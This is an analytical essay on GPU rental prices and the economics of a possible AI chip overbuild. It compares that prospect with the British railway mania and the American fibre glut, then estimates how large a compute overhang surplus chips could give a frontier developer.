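SpaceX has more reason than most providers to cut prices early, though, because its large customers can leave at 90 days' notice and it will have many new chips to rent out in 2027. Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that only deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports. Musk was not a neutral source. Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter and was due to pay it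 $3.1 billion a month from December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic's executives had told analysts that the arrangement would not last beyond the middle of 2027, but Musk said that Anthropic would very probably want far more.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also points to a glut, describing a "sudden overhang of supply" over a few weeks. But the decline in rental prices was uneven. In the week to November 28, the B300's implied rental price fell another 5.7% to $10.85, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and those of the H100 and H200 also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

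A customer declining to renew is something one would expect in a surplus, but a B300 rented at $10.85 still earns more than five times the $2.02 needed to recover its cost. Rents fell from shortage prices in November, and they would have to fall about another 80% before new B300s failed to cover their cost. Owners who borrowed expecting shortage prices to last could be in financial trouble after a much smaller fall.

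### Why a surplus of today's chips cannot last

Surplus AI chips stay competitive for less time than surplus fibre in the ground, which remains useful for decades, because newer chips soon do more work for the same electricity.

Suppose the next generation does three times the work of a B300 for the same purchase price and the same power. The owner of a new chip would also need to earn $2.02 an hour, but would supply as much computing as three B300s. Once enough new chips are available, nobody will pay more than about 67 cents for an hour on a B300. If the generation after that triples performance again, the limit falls to 22 cents, a cent above what the B300 costs to run. With two years between generations, a B300 in perfect working order would be barely worth running after four years.

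A surplus would slow this process. If B300s rented for 40 cents an hour, the new chips would earn only $1.20 an hour, and nobody could profitably build data centers for them. The old chips would stay in use, at low rents, until demand caught up or chip makers cut their prices.

A shortage of electricity speeds up the replacement of old chips, because in a building with no spare power, each old chip uses power that a better one could use. If a B300 rents for $1 an hour, a new chip in its place would earn $3. After spending $1.38 of that to repay the new equipment, the owner keeps $1.62, and running costs don't change. Replacing the B300 is therefore more profitable than keeping it, even though it rents for nearly five times its running cost. If the new chip always earns three times as much as the B300, replacement makes sense whenever the B300 rents for more than 69 cents an hour.

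The stock of chips is also growing so quickly that any given surplus soon becomes a small part of it. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. On that estimate, the 2025 chips will make up about a fifth of all chips shipped in those three years, and an even smaller share of the computing power.

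Future supply may be smaller than the industry had planned. *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI chips from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion for 2028, and from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion for 2030. It lowered its forecast of the number of chips shipped from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%, which implies that it expects chips to be much cheaper as well as fewer. A smaller supply of new chips would help the owners of old ones, but lower prices would hurt them by reducing the rent at which a new data center can compete.

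### What an old chip is worth

Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected life in their accounts. The $50,000 for a B300's servers and networking comes to about $8,300 a year over six years, or $16,700 a year over three. The longer life raises reported profits at first but leaves more value to write off if the chip becomes obsolete early. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts in late 2025 criticized any cloud company that used a six-year life.

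The shortage of 2026 made a six-year useful life for AI chips look more reasonable. H100s went on sale in 2022, yet some owners were renewing contracts at the same rates as two or three years earlier, and some of the new contracts run through 2028. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, which Ornn published in September 2026, suggests one reason. Anyone can run an open-weight model on rented chips, and Ornn found that the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that this gives older GPUs useful work after the leading developers have moved to newer chips. However, its lowest cost estimates assume that the chips are always busy, which they might not be during a surplus.

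The H100's price history shows that old chips can keep their value while every chip is in demand. It is much weaker evidence about prices in a surplus, when customers could choose newer chips. The best evidence for that case is probably from October 2025, when supply was looser and one-year H100 contracts cost 28% less than they did five months later.

Resale value would fall faster than rent. A buyer will pay no more for a used chip than the rent it should still earn, minus running costs. Suppose a used B300 can earn $1 an hour for three more years in a building that already has power. After running costs, it brings in about $6,900 a year, which is worth roughly $16,500 today to a buyer who wants a 12% return. If the rent halves to 50 cents, the chip is worth only about $6,000, almost two-thirds less, because the running costs stay the same. This matters to lenders who hold chips as security.

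### Surplus chips that nobody can use

A used chip in a warehouse is worth less than one in a working data center. Ten thousand B300s need about 21 megawatts, roughly what 17,000 American homes use, and a building that can remove the heat. If grid power limits construction, a buyer may get the chips for almost nothing but have no place to run them.

Networking matters most for training. A company can run inference on small, separate groups of servers, but a large training run needs one big, tightly connected cluster. Fifty scattered lots of 1,000 chips therefore can't replace one cluster of 50,000 for such a run, and a surplus made up of small lots would help inference more than frontier training. If Musk's account of SpaceX's prices is right, small deployments were already getting cheaper in November, while tightly connected clusters were not.

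Buyers also need engineers. Developers that rent very large clusters often take bare machines because they have the staff to run them. SemiAnalysis notes that these developers also help design the storage and networks. A university or small company that bought the same cluster cheaply would first have to hire people to operate it.

Contracts can keep even idle chips off the market. A developer that has reserved capacity for five years may prefer to hold it for future research. In early 2026, AI labs were renewing their leases on old H100s and H200s, which kept those chips from reaching other customers. Short leases make it easier for chips to return to the market. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that SpaceX's 90-day clauses would let Google and Anthropic leave if cheaper compute appeared, which would release a large number of chips at once.

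Export rules can move a surplus from one country to another. In November the US government barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis expects the rule to send more chips to the United States, where they would add to supply.

### When low prices create enough new demand

Cheaper compute attracts new uses, and the price elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity they buy by about 2%, so they spend more in total. If it is 0.5, the quantity rises by only about 0.5%, and they spend less. If it is 1, total spending stays the same.

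The elasticity of demand determines how far rents must fall before customers take all the available chips. If *k* is capacity divided by what customers would buy at the repaying rent of $2.02, and *e* is the elasticity, rent settles at $2.02 × *k*<sup>−1/*e*</sup>. Owners will switch chips off rather than rent them for less than 21 cents. The table uses the B300's costs and assumes constant elasticity.

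| Elasticity | Rent with 50% too much capacity | Rent with twice as much capacity as needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.40 | $0.21, with some chips off |
| 0.5 | $0.90 | $0.51 |
| 1 | $1.35 | $1.01 |
| 2 | $1.65 | $1.43 |

Every chip is used in all but one of these cases, but the owner does not recover the full cost in any of them. New uses can keep chips busy, but owners can recover their costs in full only if customers buy more at $2.02.

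Data on AI services give a rough idea of the elasticity. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers used 79% more paid tokens in November 2026 than in October, while the average price fell 39% and total spending rose 8%. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2 (ln 1.79 / ln(1/0.61)).

But use would have grown even at constant prices. If that growth was 21% for the month, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year, lower prices explain only a 48% increase, and the elasticity drops to about 0.8. That adjustment may be too large, because falling prices presumably caused part of the tenfold growth. The average price is also misleading, because it falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts its prices. One month of such data is not enough to determine whether the elasticity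 is above or below 1.

The elasticity for chips is probably lower than the elasticity for tokens, at least in the short run, because rent is only part of what a token costs. If chips and data centers account for 30% of the price of a token, Gartner's upper limit, then halving rents makes tokens only 15% cheaper, even if developers pass on the whole saving. An elasticity of 0.8 to 1.2 for tokens then becomes roughly 0.25 to 0.35 for chips, which is near the top of the table, where rents fall furthest. Developers' own research could raise the figure, since a laboratory that lacks the chips to test all its ideas would run more experiments if compute were cheaper.

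In early 2026 SemiAnalysis called demand for tokens "relatively inelastic (for now)" because AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. This helped chip owners while rents were rising, since customers with such returns will pay more before they cut back. In a surplus it would hurt owners, because a company that already earns five dollars for each dollar it spends on AI is probably not limiting its use because of price. It may need time to reorganize its work or check the results, which lower rents would do little to speed up.

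## What became of overbuilt railways and fibre networks

Some people welcome investment bubbles because the public keeps the benefit of what was built even when investors lose their money. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has distinguished harmful financial bubbles from industrial ones, which may do good. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, finds a solid theory behind the idea. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US companies captured only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, a data center could be worth building for society even if it bankrupted its owners.

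The claim about AI is that a bust would leave behind cheap computing capacity, which would then speed up progress. The usual precedents are the British railways of the 1840s and the American fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s. Both stayed in use after their investors had lost fortunes. But people would also have used them if companies had built them more slowly, so their survival is weak evidence for the claim. Better evidence would be use growing faster, or prices falling faster, after the crash than before it.

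### The British railway mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Each new line needed an act of Parliament so that the company could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts that at 7.3% of British GDP, while Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, use an estimate of 6.7%. The $700 billion of AI spending in 2026 is a little over 2% of US GDP, so the railway boom was about three times as large relative to the economy.

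Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by the end of 1849. Most of the new track opened while prices were falling. Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* for 1858 lists 296 miles opened in 1845, 1,182 in 1848 and 625 in 1850. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line and earning a little from it was better than abandoning it. Owners of half-built data centers would face the same choice between finishing and abandoning them.

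Many planned railway lines were never built. By the end of 1858, companies had opened 88% of the mileage that Parliament approved in 1845, but only 49% of the mileage from 1846 and 23% from 1847. The most excessive plans came last, and a large part of them incurred only legal and surveying fees.

Railway shareholders had hoped for dividends of 10%, but from 1849 to 1858 they received an average of about 2.8% a year, slightly less than safe government bonds paid (Odlyzko, 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) argues that the main problem was that the new lines cost more than their promoters had promised and earned less, although fraud, which contemporaries blamed, was also common. The promoters of the East Anglian Railway expected to spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a mile each year, or 12% of the cost,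 before running expenses. The line cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 it took in £687 a mile, less than 4% of the cost.

Historians disagree about whether the managers were foolish. Campbell and Turner compare the railways' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would have been better off if none had expanded, but each was worse off standing still while its rivals built. They tested this with railway timetables from 1843 and 1850, using a computer to remove one stretch of line at a time and look for another way to make each journey. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute, and by 1850 the share had fallen to 29%. No other company offered an alternative on 66% of the established companies' routes in 1850. If the established companies had made the same mergers but built no new lines, that figure would have been 55%.

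McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways began the expansion themselves. If so, building by others doesn't fully excuse theirs. Either account fits the cloud companies of 2026, which are also large incumbents building partly to keep their market share.

### Fares and traffic after the crash

The surplus made train travel only modestly cheaper. Between 1843 and 1850, established companies' average fares fell from 2.6 to 2.2 pence a mile in first class (15%) and from 1.2 to 0.9 pence in third (25%). Some of the fall was due to an 1844 act that required railways to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile. Fares then stopped falling, and in England they were slightly higher in 1858 than in 1852.

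Railways had less room to cut prices than owners of AI chips do. Running expenses took about half of a railway's receipts, so a company that halved its fares would have had almost nothing left unless many more people travelled. Running a B300 chip costs only about a tenth of the rent its owner needs to break even. Surplus chips could therefore become far cheaper, relative to their full cost, than surplus trains ever did.

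There is also little sign that traffic grew faster after the crash. These growth rates come from the totals in Ville (2004), in *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900*.

| Period | Growth in passengers per year | Growth in freight per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1842–1850 | 14% | about 27% |
| 1850–1860 | 8% | 9% |
| 1860–1870 | 8% | 7% |
| 1870–1880 | 6% | 3% |

Traffic grew fastest while the lines were opening, and growth slowed once the surplus was in place. Some of the early growth did not depend on new track. In the year to June 1846, passenger numbers rose by 30% while the network grew by 18%, at a time of falling fares and a strong economy. The table is evidence against the idea that cheap capacity made growth speed up again. It does not prove that the extra track had no effect, because growth from a small base usually slows anyway.

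The benefit to the public was nevertheless large. The historian G. R. Hawke estimated that moving passengers and goods by rail instead of by road and canal saved about 2.5% of national income in 1850, 6.5% in 1855 and 7% to 11% in 1865, according to a summary by the history blogger richardjohnbr (2008). For much of that time, shareholders earned less than they would have from government bonds. The savings come from the whole network, though, including the profitable lines of the 1830s and everything built after the mania.

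### How long the railways took to fill

Revenue and passengers per mile both took about eleven years to return to their levels before the new lines opened, which shows roughly when traffic caught up with the track. On Odlyzko's 2010 figures, revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and passed its 1845 level in 1856. Dividing the passenger totals in Campbell and Turner and in Galton's report by the miles open gives about 14,400 passengers per mile in 1845, 10,600 in 1850 and 15,200 in 1856.

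That could be too short, because Odlyzko's later paper puts revenue in 1845 much higher, at £3,470 a mile, and the railways were still taking in only £2,715 a mile in 1857. It could also be too long, because the old average was the wrong standard for the many new lines that ran through thinly populated country, where traffic would never match that of the main lines.

The mania probably brought construction forward more than it changed what Britain eventually built. From 1851 to 1858, companies opened about 365 miles of railway a year. If they had built at that pace from 1845, the network would have reached its 1850 length in about 1857, so the public got those lines up to seven years early. The gain may have been smaller, because without the mania investors would have lost less and might have built faster than that.

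William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that the mania left Britain with a badly designed rail network that has caused problems ever since. But Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning in the 1840s would probably have done even worse, because almost nobody then understood what railways would be used for.

The crash after the 1840s railway mania did not put investors off for long. Parliament approved only 8 miles of new line in 1850, but 940 in 1853. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another mania that added about as much track as that of the 1840s. The mania of the 1830s had looked like a failure when share prices collapsed, but the lines it paid for became profitable within a few years. If AI follows this precedent, an overbuild might keep investors away for less than a decade.

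### American fibre from 1996 to 2003

The American telecommunications boom began in 1997 and ended in a bust in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traces both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. Companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fibre networks in the United States, about 1% of annual GDP at the time.

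Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than tenfold a year. Executives of WorldCom, a large carrier, were still repeating the claim in May 2000 and predicting at least another millionfold increase within five years. Odlyzko found at the time that traffic was only doubling each year, as he recalls in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* At that rate, traffic would grow 32-fold in five years.

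Building to such forecasts for even a few years produces an enormous surplus. Suppose carriers had prepared for three years of tenfold annual growth, and traffic had only doubled each year. They would have had room for 1,000 times the original traffic but carried only eight times as much, leaving more than 99% of the capacity unused. If traffic kept doubling every year, it would take another seven years to fill the network.

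However, carriers could buy that capacity in stages. Most of the cost of a fibre route is digging the trench and laying the duct, the pipe that holds the cable. Once the trench is open, extra strands are cheap, so it makes sense to install many more than anyone needs. The expensive lasers and receivers can be added when a strand is needed. A route with 5 of its 100 strands in use may therefore be a sensible investment, and the low share of fibre in use, which people often cite as proof of the glut, overstates the waste. The owner of an idle AI chip, by contrast, has already paid for nearly everything needed to run it.

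Counting the networks also exaggerated how much companies had built. Carriers leased or swapped capacity on one another's routes, so several could include the same cable in their national networks. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the miles each carrier owned from the miles it shared, and concludes that entry was excessive only in swaps and leases, not in physical building. Its test looks for signs that companies expanded for strategic reasons, such as discouraging rivals, so it could miss companies that laid far too much cable because they sincerely believed in tenfold growth.

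### How much of the cheap bandwidth came from the glut

Bandwidth was already getting cheaper before the crash, and it became much cheaper afterwards. Engineers kept finding ways to send more data down the same fibre, for example by using more colours of light at once. If better equipment doubles what a fibre can carry every year at the same cost, the cost per unit of data halves every year even without a glut. Only a decline beyond that rate could be attributed to the surplus. The surplus probably did lower prices further, since carriers that bought networks out of bankruptcy did not have to recover the original cost, but the size of this effect is uncertain.

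Better equipment also made the glut last longer. If traffic and the capacity of each strand both double every year, the strands already in use can carry all the new traffic and the unused ones stay dark. The seven years in the example above could then extend indefinitely. But better optics also made old fibre more valuable, because a carrier could attach new equipment to fibre already in the ground. The owner of an H100 can't upgrade it this way and can only replace it with a better chip.

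The surplus also could not quickly change how most people used the internet, because it was in cables between cities. In 2000, most American households with internet access still dialed in over an ordinary telephone line, and cheap long-distance capacity did little for them until telephone and cable companies upgraded their local connections. Services such as YouTube, which began in 2005, needed both home broadband and cheap long-distance capacity. Both contributed to online video, so its arrival after the crash does not show how much was due to the glut.

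The belief behind the fibre boom was false, and traffic data could have corrected it. AI companies have better evidence of rapid growth, since Google's token count grew more than tenfold a year up to May 2026. They would come closest to repeating the fibre companies' mistake if they assumed that demand for chips grows as fast as the token count.

### Infrastructure or production plant

The railway and fibre precedents apply to AI only if data centers resemble railways and cables in relevant ways. Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London who studies technological revolutions, thinks they do not. She argues that infrastructure opens up markets, as a railway does when it lets a factory sell to towns it could not reach before. Such a network earns little until most of it exists, so a bubble can be useful. An AI data center instead makes a product that is sold over the existing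 internet. Perez therefore compares data centers to "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants", as quoted in Transformer.

Perez's distinction matters more for the long-run effect on the rest of the economy than for whether a bust could speed up AI itself. A bankrupt steel plant can still make cheap steel. Similarly, a developer can train a model on surplus chips rented at a low price, whether or not the chips count as infrastructure, as long as it does so before they are obsolete.

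Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, raises more practical objections in the same article. Companies are building AI data centers to last perhaps three to five years. He says "a GPU-based data center is not good for much else," and many sites are near cheap power and far from the people who might use them. He expects that many of these data centers could be stranded if spending on training dried up.

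Events since then have weakened parts of this case. H100s were still in demand after four years, and AI chips now have plenty of use in inference as well as training. Distance is also a minor problem for most uses of a language model. As one reader of the article pointed out, a signal can travel from San Francisco to the east coast and back in under a tenth of a second, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin its answer. But Greenstein is right that the chips have few uses outside AI, so owners would struggle to repurpose them if demand for AI fell short.

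A more hopeful view is that the buildings and power connections will outlast the chips, much as ducts outlast the fibre inside them. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, says the facilities "will be worth something to someone in the longer term", even if today's investors lose out.

The costs of a B300 give a rough idea of what leftover buildings would be worth. A new chip has to earn $2.02 an hour, of which 43 cents repays the building. If the next owner got a powered building for nothing after a bust, a new chip in it would need to earn only $1.59, or 21% less. If the owner paid half the original price, the saving would be about 11%. Inheriting the duct and trench for fibre saves far more, because they are most of the cost.

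An inherited building could be worth more than this where electricity is scarce, because the new owner would also avoid waiting several years for a grid connection. But that would help only once somebody wanted to install new chips, and nobody would during a surplus. Later chips may also need more power or cooling per rack than an old building can supply.

The table compares these assets. The absorption time for AI chips is calculated for a surplus of twice the capacity needed and assumes that construction stops.

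| Asset | Useful life | Time to absorb the surplus | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Many decades | About 11 years from the 1845 level, possibly longer | Passenger numbers doubled in five years as lines opened, then grew more slowly |
| US long-distance fibre | Decades for the ducts, less for the fibre | About 7 years if carriers built for three years of tenfold growth, longer with better optics | Use kept growing; the glut's share of the credit is uncertain |
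| AI chips | About 3 to 7 years | 1 year if demand for compute doubles annually, nearly 4 if it grows 20% a year | Low rents could raise use, but only until the chips are obsolete |
| AI buildings and power connections | About 20 years for the buildings | Until owners want to install new chips again | Could make the next generation of compute up to a fifth cheaper |

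## How large a compute overhang an overbuild could create

Surplus AI chips would stay useful for only a few years, so they could cause a sudden jump in capability only if developers started using many of them soon after a crash. The size of the jump would depend on how much extra compute a developer could get and how the developer used it.

### What an overhang is

Writers on AI use the word "overhang" for at least two different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the older meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software. The first such system would then soon be one of many. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI might develop.)

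AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, uses "overhang" to mean how much leading developers could quickly increase capability if nobody stopped them, especially by enlarging their training runs.

Each definition misses part of what could happen after an overbuild. Bostrom's concerns the arrival of new software, which a crash would not cause. Stein-Perlman's focuses mainly on training, but final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and a developer could use surplus chips in other ways. It is more useful here to define a compute overhang broadly, as how far a developer could quickly raise capability by using existing compute that it is not yet using.

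Most of the debate about overhangs concerns government pauses. The fear is that if a government limits training for several years while chips keep improving, developers will leap ahead when the limit ends. Stein-Perlman notes that a fall in the cost of compute could also let developers scale up quickly, but he sets that case aside. That case is the relevant one for an overbuild. Developers have the money to scale up when a pause ends, but after a crash many may be short of money, even though they are allowed to scale up.

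### A developer that quadruples its compute

The size of an overhang is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the compute a developer could use to the compute it uses now. If the developer could use ten times as much, the overhang is one order of magnitude. Surplus chips created almost no overhang in late 2026 because demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, as Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates.

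If a crash left 30% of the world's AI compute idle and a developer with 10% rented all the idle compute, the developer would have four times as much as before, an overhang of 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the compute in its largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year, a fourfold increase equals about ten months of growth (log 4 / log 5 = 0.86 years).

The value of a fourfold increase in compute depends on the growth rate it is compared with. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing only 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which a fourfold increase is worth 21 months of growth. Training compute could grow faster for a while because developers were giving training a larger share of their chips. At Anthropic, a fourfold increase would be unremarkable because the company's spending on compute grows that much every year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute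 spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

After an overbuild, a large developer could expand its compute unusually quickly because the buildings and chips would already be there. Normally, even a large developer with enough money can't quadruple its compute in a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the wait is about half a year for an order of tens of thousands of GPUs and two to three years for a very large data center, and it expects each tenfold increase in scale to add roughly another year.

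Cheap chips would also change how developers decide to expand. Epoch AI argues that because returns are so uncertain, firms scale up in steps, seeing what each product earns before they pay for the next step. A developer that could rent surplus chips for a year would risk far less on a big step than one that had to build its own capacity.

A developer would still need a lot of cash to rent surplus compute. By Josh You's figures, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. Renting an additional three times as much compute would cost $120 billion a year at the same prices, or $24 billion if prices fell by 80%. Anthropic would also have to keep paying the old prices for its existing compute under its take-or-pay contracts. A hyperscaler could afford this more easily than a developer that depended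 on nervous investors.

Rivals would want the same chips. If three developers with 10% each split the surplus evenly, each would only double its compute and gain about five months.

### When the advantage runs out

The crash that made chips cheap would also stop companies from building new data centers, so the compute that never gets built counts against the developer's early gain.

Suppose that the world's capacity would have grown 2.3-fold a year without the crash but grows only 1.3-fold a year after it. Suppose also that the developer holds 40% of capacity from the first day, instead of the 10% it would have kept. After one year it has 2.3 times as much compute as it would have had without the crash (4 × 1.3 / 2.3). After two years it has 1.3 times as much, and after three years only 0.7 times. The first row of the table shows this example, and the other rows use different growth rates.

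| Yearly growth without a crash | Yearly growth after a crash | Compute compared with no crash, after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Developer falls behind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.3 times | 1.3 times | 0.7 times | 29 months |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.1 times | 1.1 times | 0.6 times | 25 months |
| 3.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.2 times | 18 months |
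| 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.9 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | 51 months |
| 4-fold, for a fast-growing developer | 1.3-fold | 1.3 times | 0.4 times | 0.1 times | 15 months |

Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, also of Epoch AI, found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow to match it, so 2.5-fold a year is the better guess for the next few years.

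At that rate, the chips sold in the latest year make up 60% of all capacity. For total capacity to grow only 1.3-fold the next year, sales would have to fall by half, which would be a severe crash. By comparison, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of chip shipments from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%. The fourth row shows a milder slowdown, in which sales still rise by a third in the first year. The developer then stays ahead for more than four years, but a mild slowdown probably wouldn't leave 30% of the world's compute idle.

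These calculations favor the developer by assuming that the surplus chips are as good as its own, that it gets them immediately, and that it keeps 40% of the world's compute while demand recovers. If it lost the rented chips and fell back to a 10% share by the third year, it would have only 14% of the compute it would have had without the crash, at the growth rates in the second row.

These figures in one respect understate how long a developer's lead lasts, because what it learns from an experiment remains useful after the chips are gone. If we count all the computing done since the crash, the developer in the second row stays ahead for a little over three years instead of two.

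### Larger training runs and more experiments

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to translate compute into capability. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

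In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's algorithms *A*, so that *Y* = *F*(*AC*). Algorithms improve as the developer spends compute *E* on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *λ* measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and *β* measures how much harder it gets to find good ideas as algorithms improve. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually does too, at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*. Since both compute and the time horizon have grown at steady rates, Whitfill and his coauthors conclude that growth in one is proportional to growth in the other.

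To test part of this, they looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose developers trained models of different sizes by nearly the same method. Time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. However, the test covered only two families, and the curve flattened somewhat at the top.

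They estimate a slope of 0.454. A developer that quadrupled its training compute and changed nothing else would lengthen its models' time horizon by a factor of 1.9 (4<sup>0.454</sup>), a gain that took about six months at the old pace. That is less than the ten months calculated earlier because training compute was only one source of progress, and better algorithms supplied much of the rest.

Extra experiments would add to this gain more slowly. An appendix to the paper uses an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With that value, a developer that permanently quadrupled its compute for both training and experiments would eventually lengthen its time horizon 3.4-fold, equivalent to about a year of progress. A surplus that disappeared after two years would produce only part of that gain.

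The developer might not have enough researchers to use the extra chips well. The same appendix includes a version of the model in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments, with researchers given about two-thirds of the weight. In that version, quadrupling the chips without hiring anyone raises combined research effort by only 58% (4<sup>0.33</sup>).

The location of idle chips matters more for large training runs, which need tightly connected chips, than for experiments, most of which are small enough to run separately at different sites. If no idle data center were larger than a developer's biggest cluster, the developer could enlarge its training runs only by splitting them between sites with slower links.

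Data may be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of the public training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their runs used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, far fewer than frontier models use, so the ratio could be different at full scale. If data matters this much, a developer that gets four times the chips but no better data will gain less than it expects, though it could use some of the chips to generate and filter data.

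Developers also learn from each training run how to do the next. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations to go better if the developer did one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could scale up a thousandfold at once, but a weaker reason to doubt a fourfold jump, which is smaller than a normal year's growth in training compute.

### More inference for each task

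A developer can also get better results from an existing model, without more training, by letting it work longer on each request. The model then writes out more intermediate steps or makes more attempts before it answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says this produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

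Running more inference is probably the quickest use for surplus chips, and it works on small, scattered groups of them. But developers already gain a lot of inference capacity every year. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, quadrupling that capacity would bring forward about eleven months of normal growth.

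More inference compute does not improve performance equally on all tasks. Epoch AI checked whether progress on four measures of capability accelerated around the time developers began using much more compute per answer. The measure based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

Developers can also use extra inference for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen text after their initial training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts is inference, so a developer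 could spread much of that work across many sites. Scattered surplus chips may therefore be more useful for reinforcement learning than for initial training.

### AI agents that do research

A developer could also use surplus chips to run more AI agents that write code, design experiments and check results. Bostrom's meaning of overhang is relevant here because a developer that already had a capable research agent could run many more copies of it.

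Agents could also ease the shortage of researchers. If they could fully replace researchers, a developer that quadrupled both its agents and its experiments would quadruple its research effort, compared with the 58% gain from quadrupling experiments alone. Agents in late 2026 could do only part of a researcher's work, so the actual gain would fall between these two figures.

The best evidence that agents already speed up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they tentatively credit AI assistance with about 80%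 of the acceleration and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

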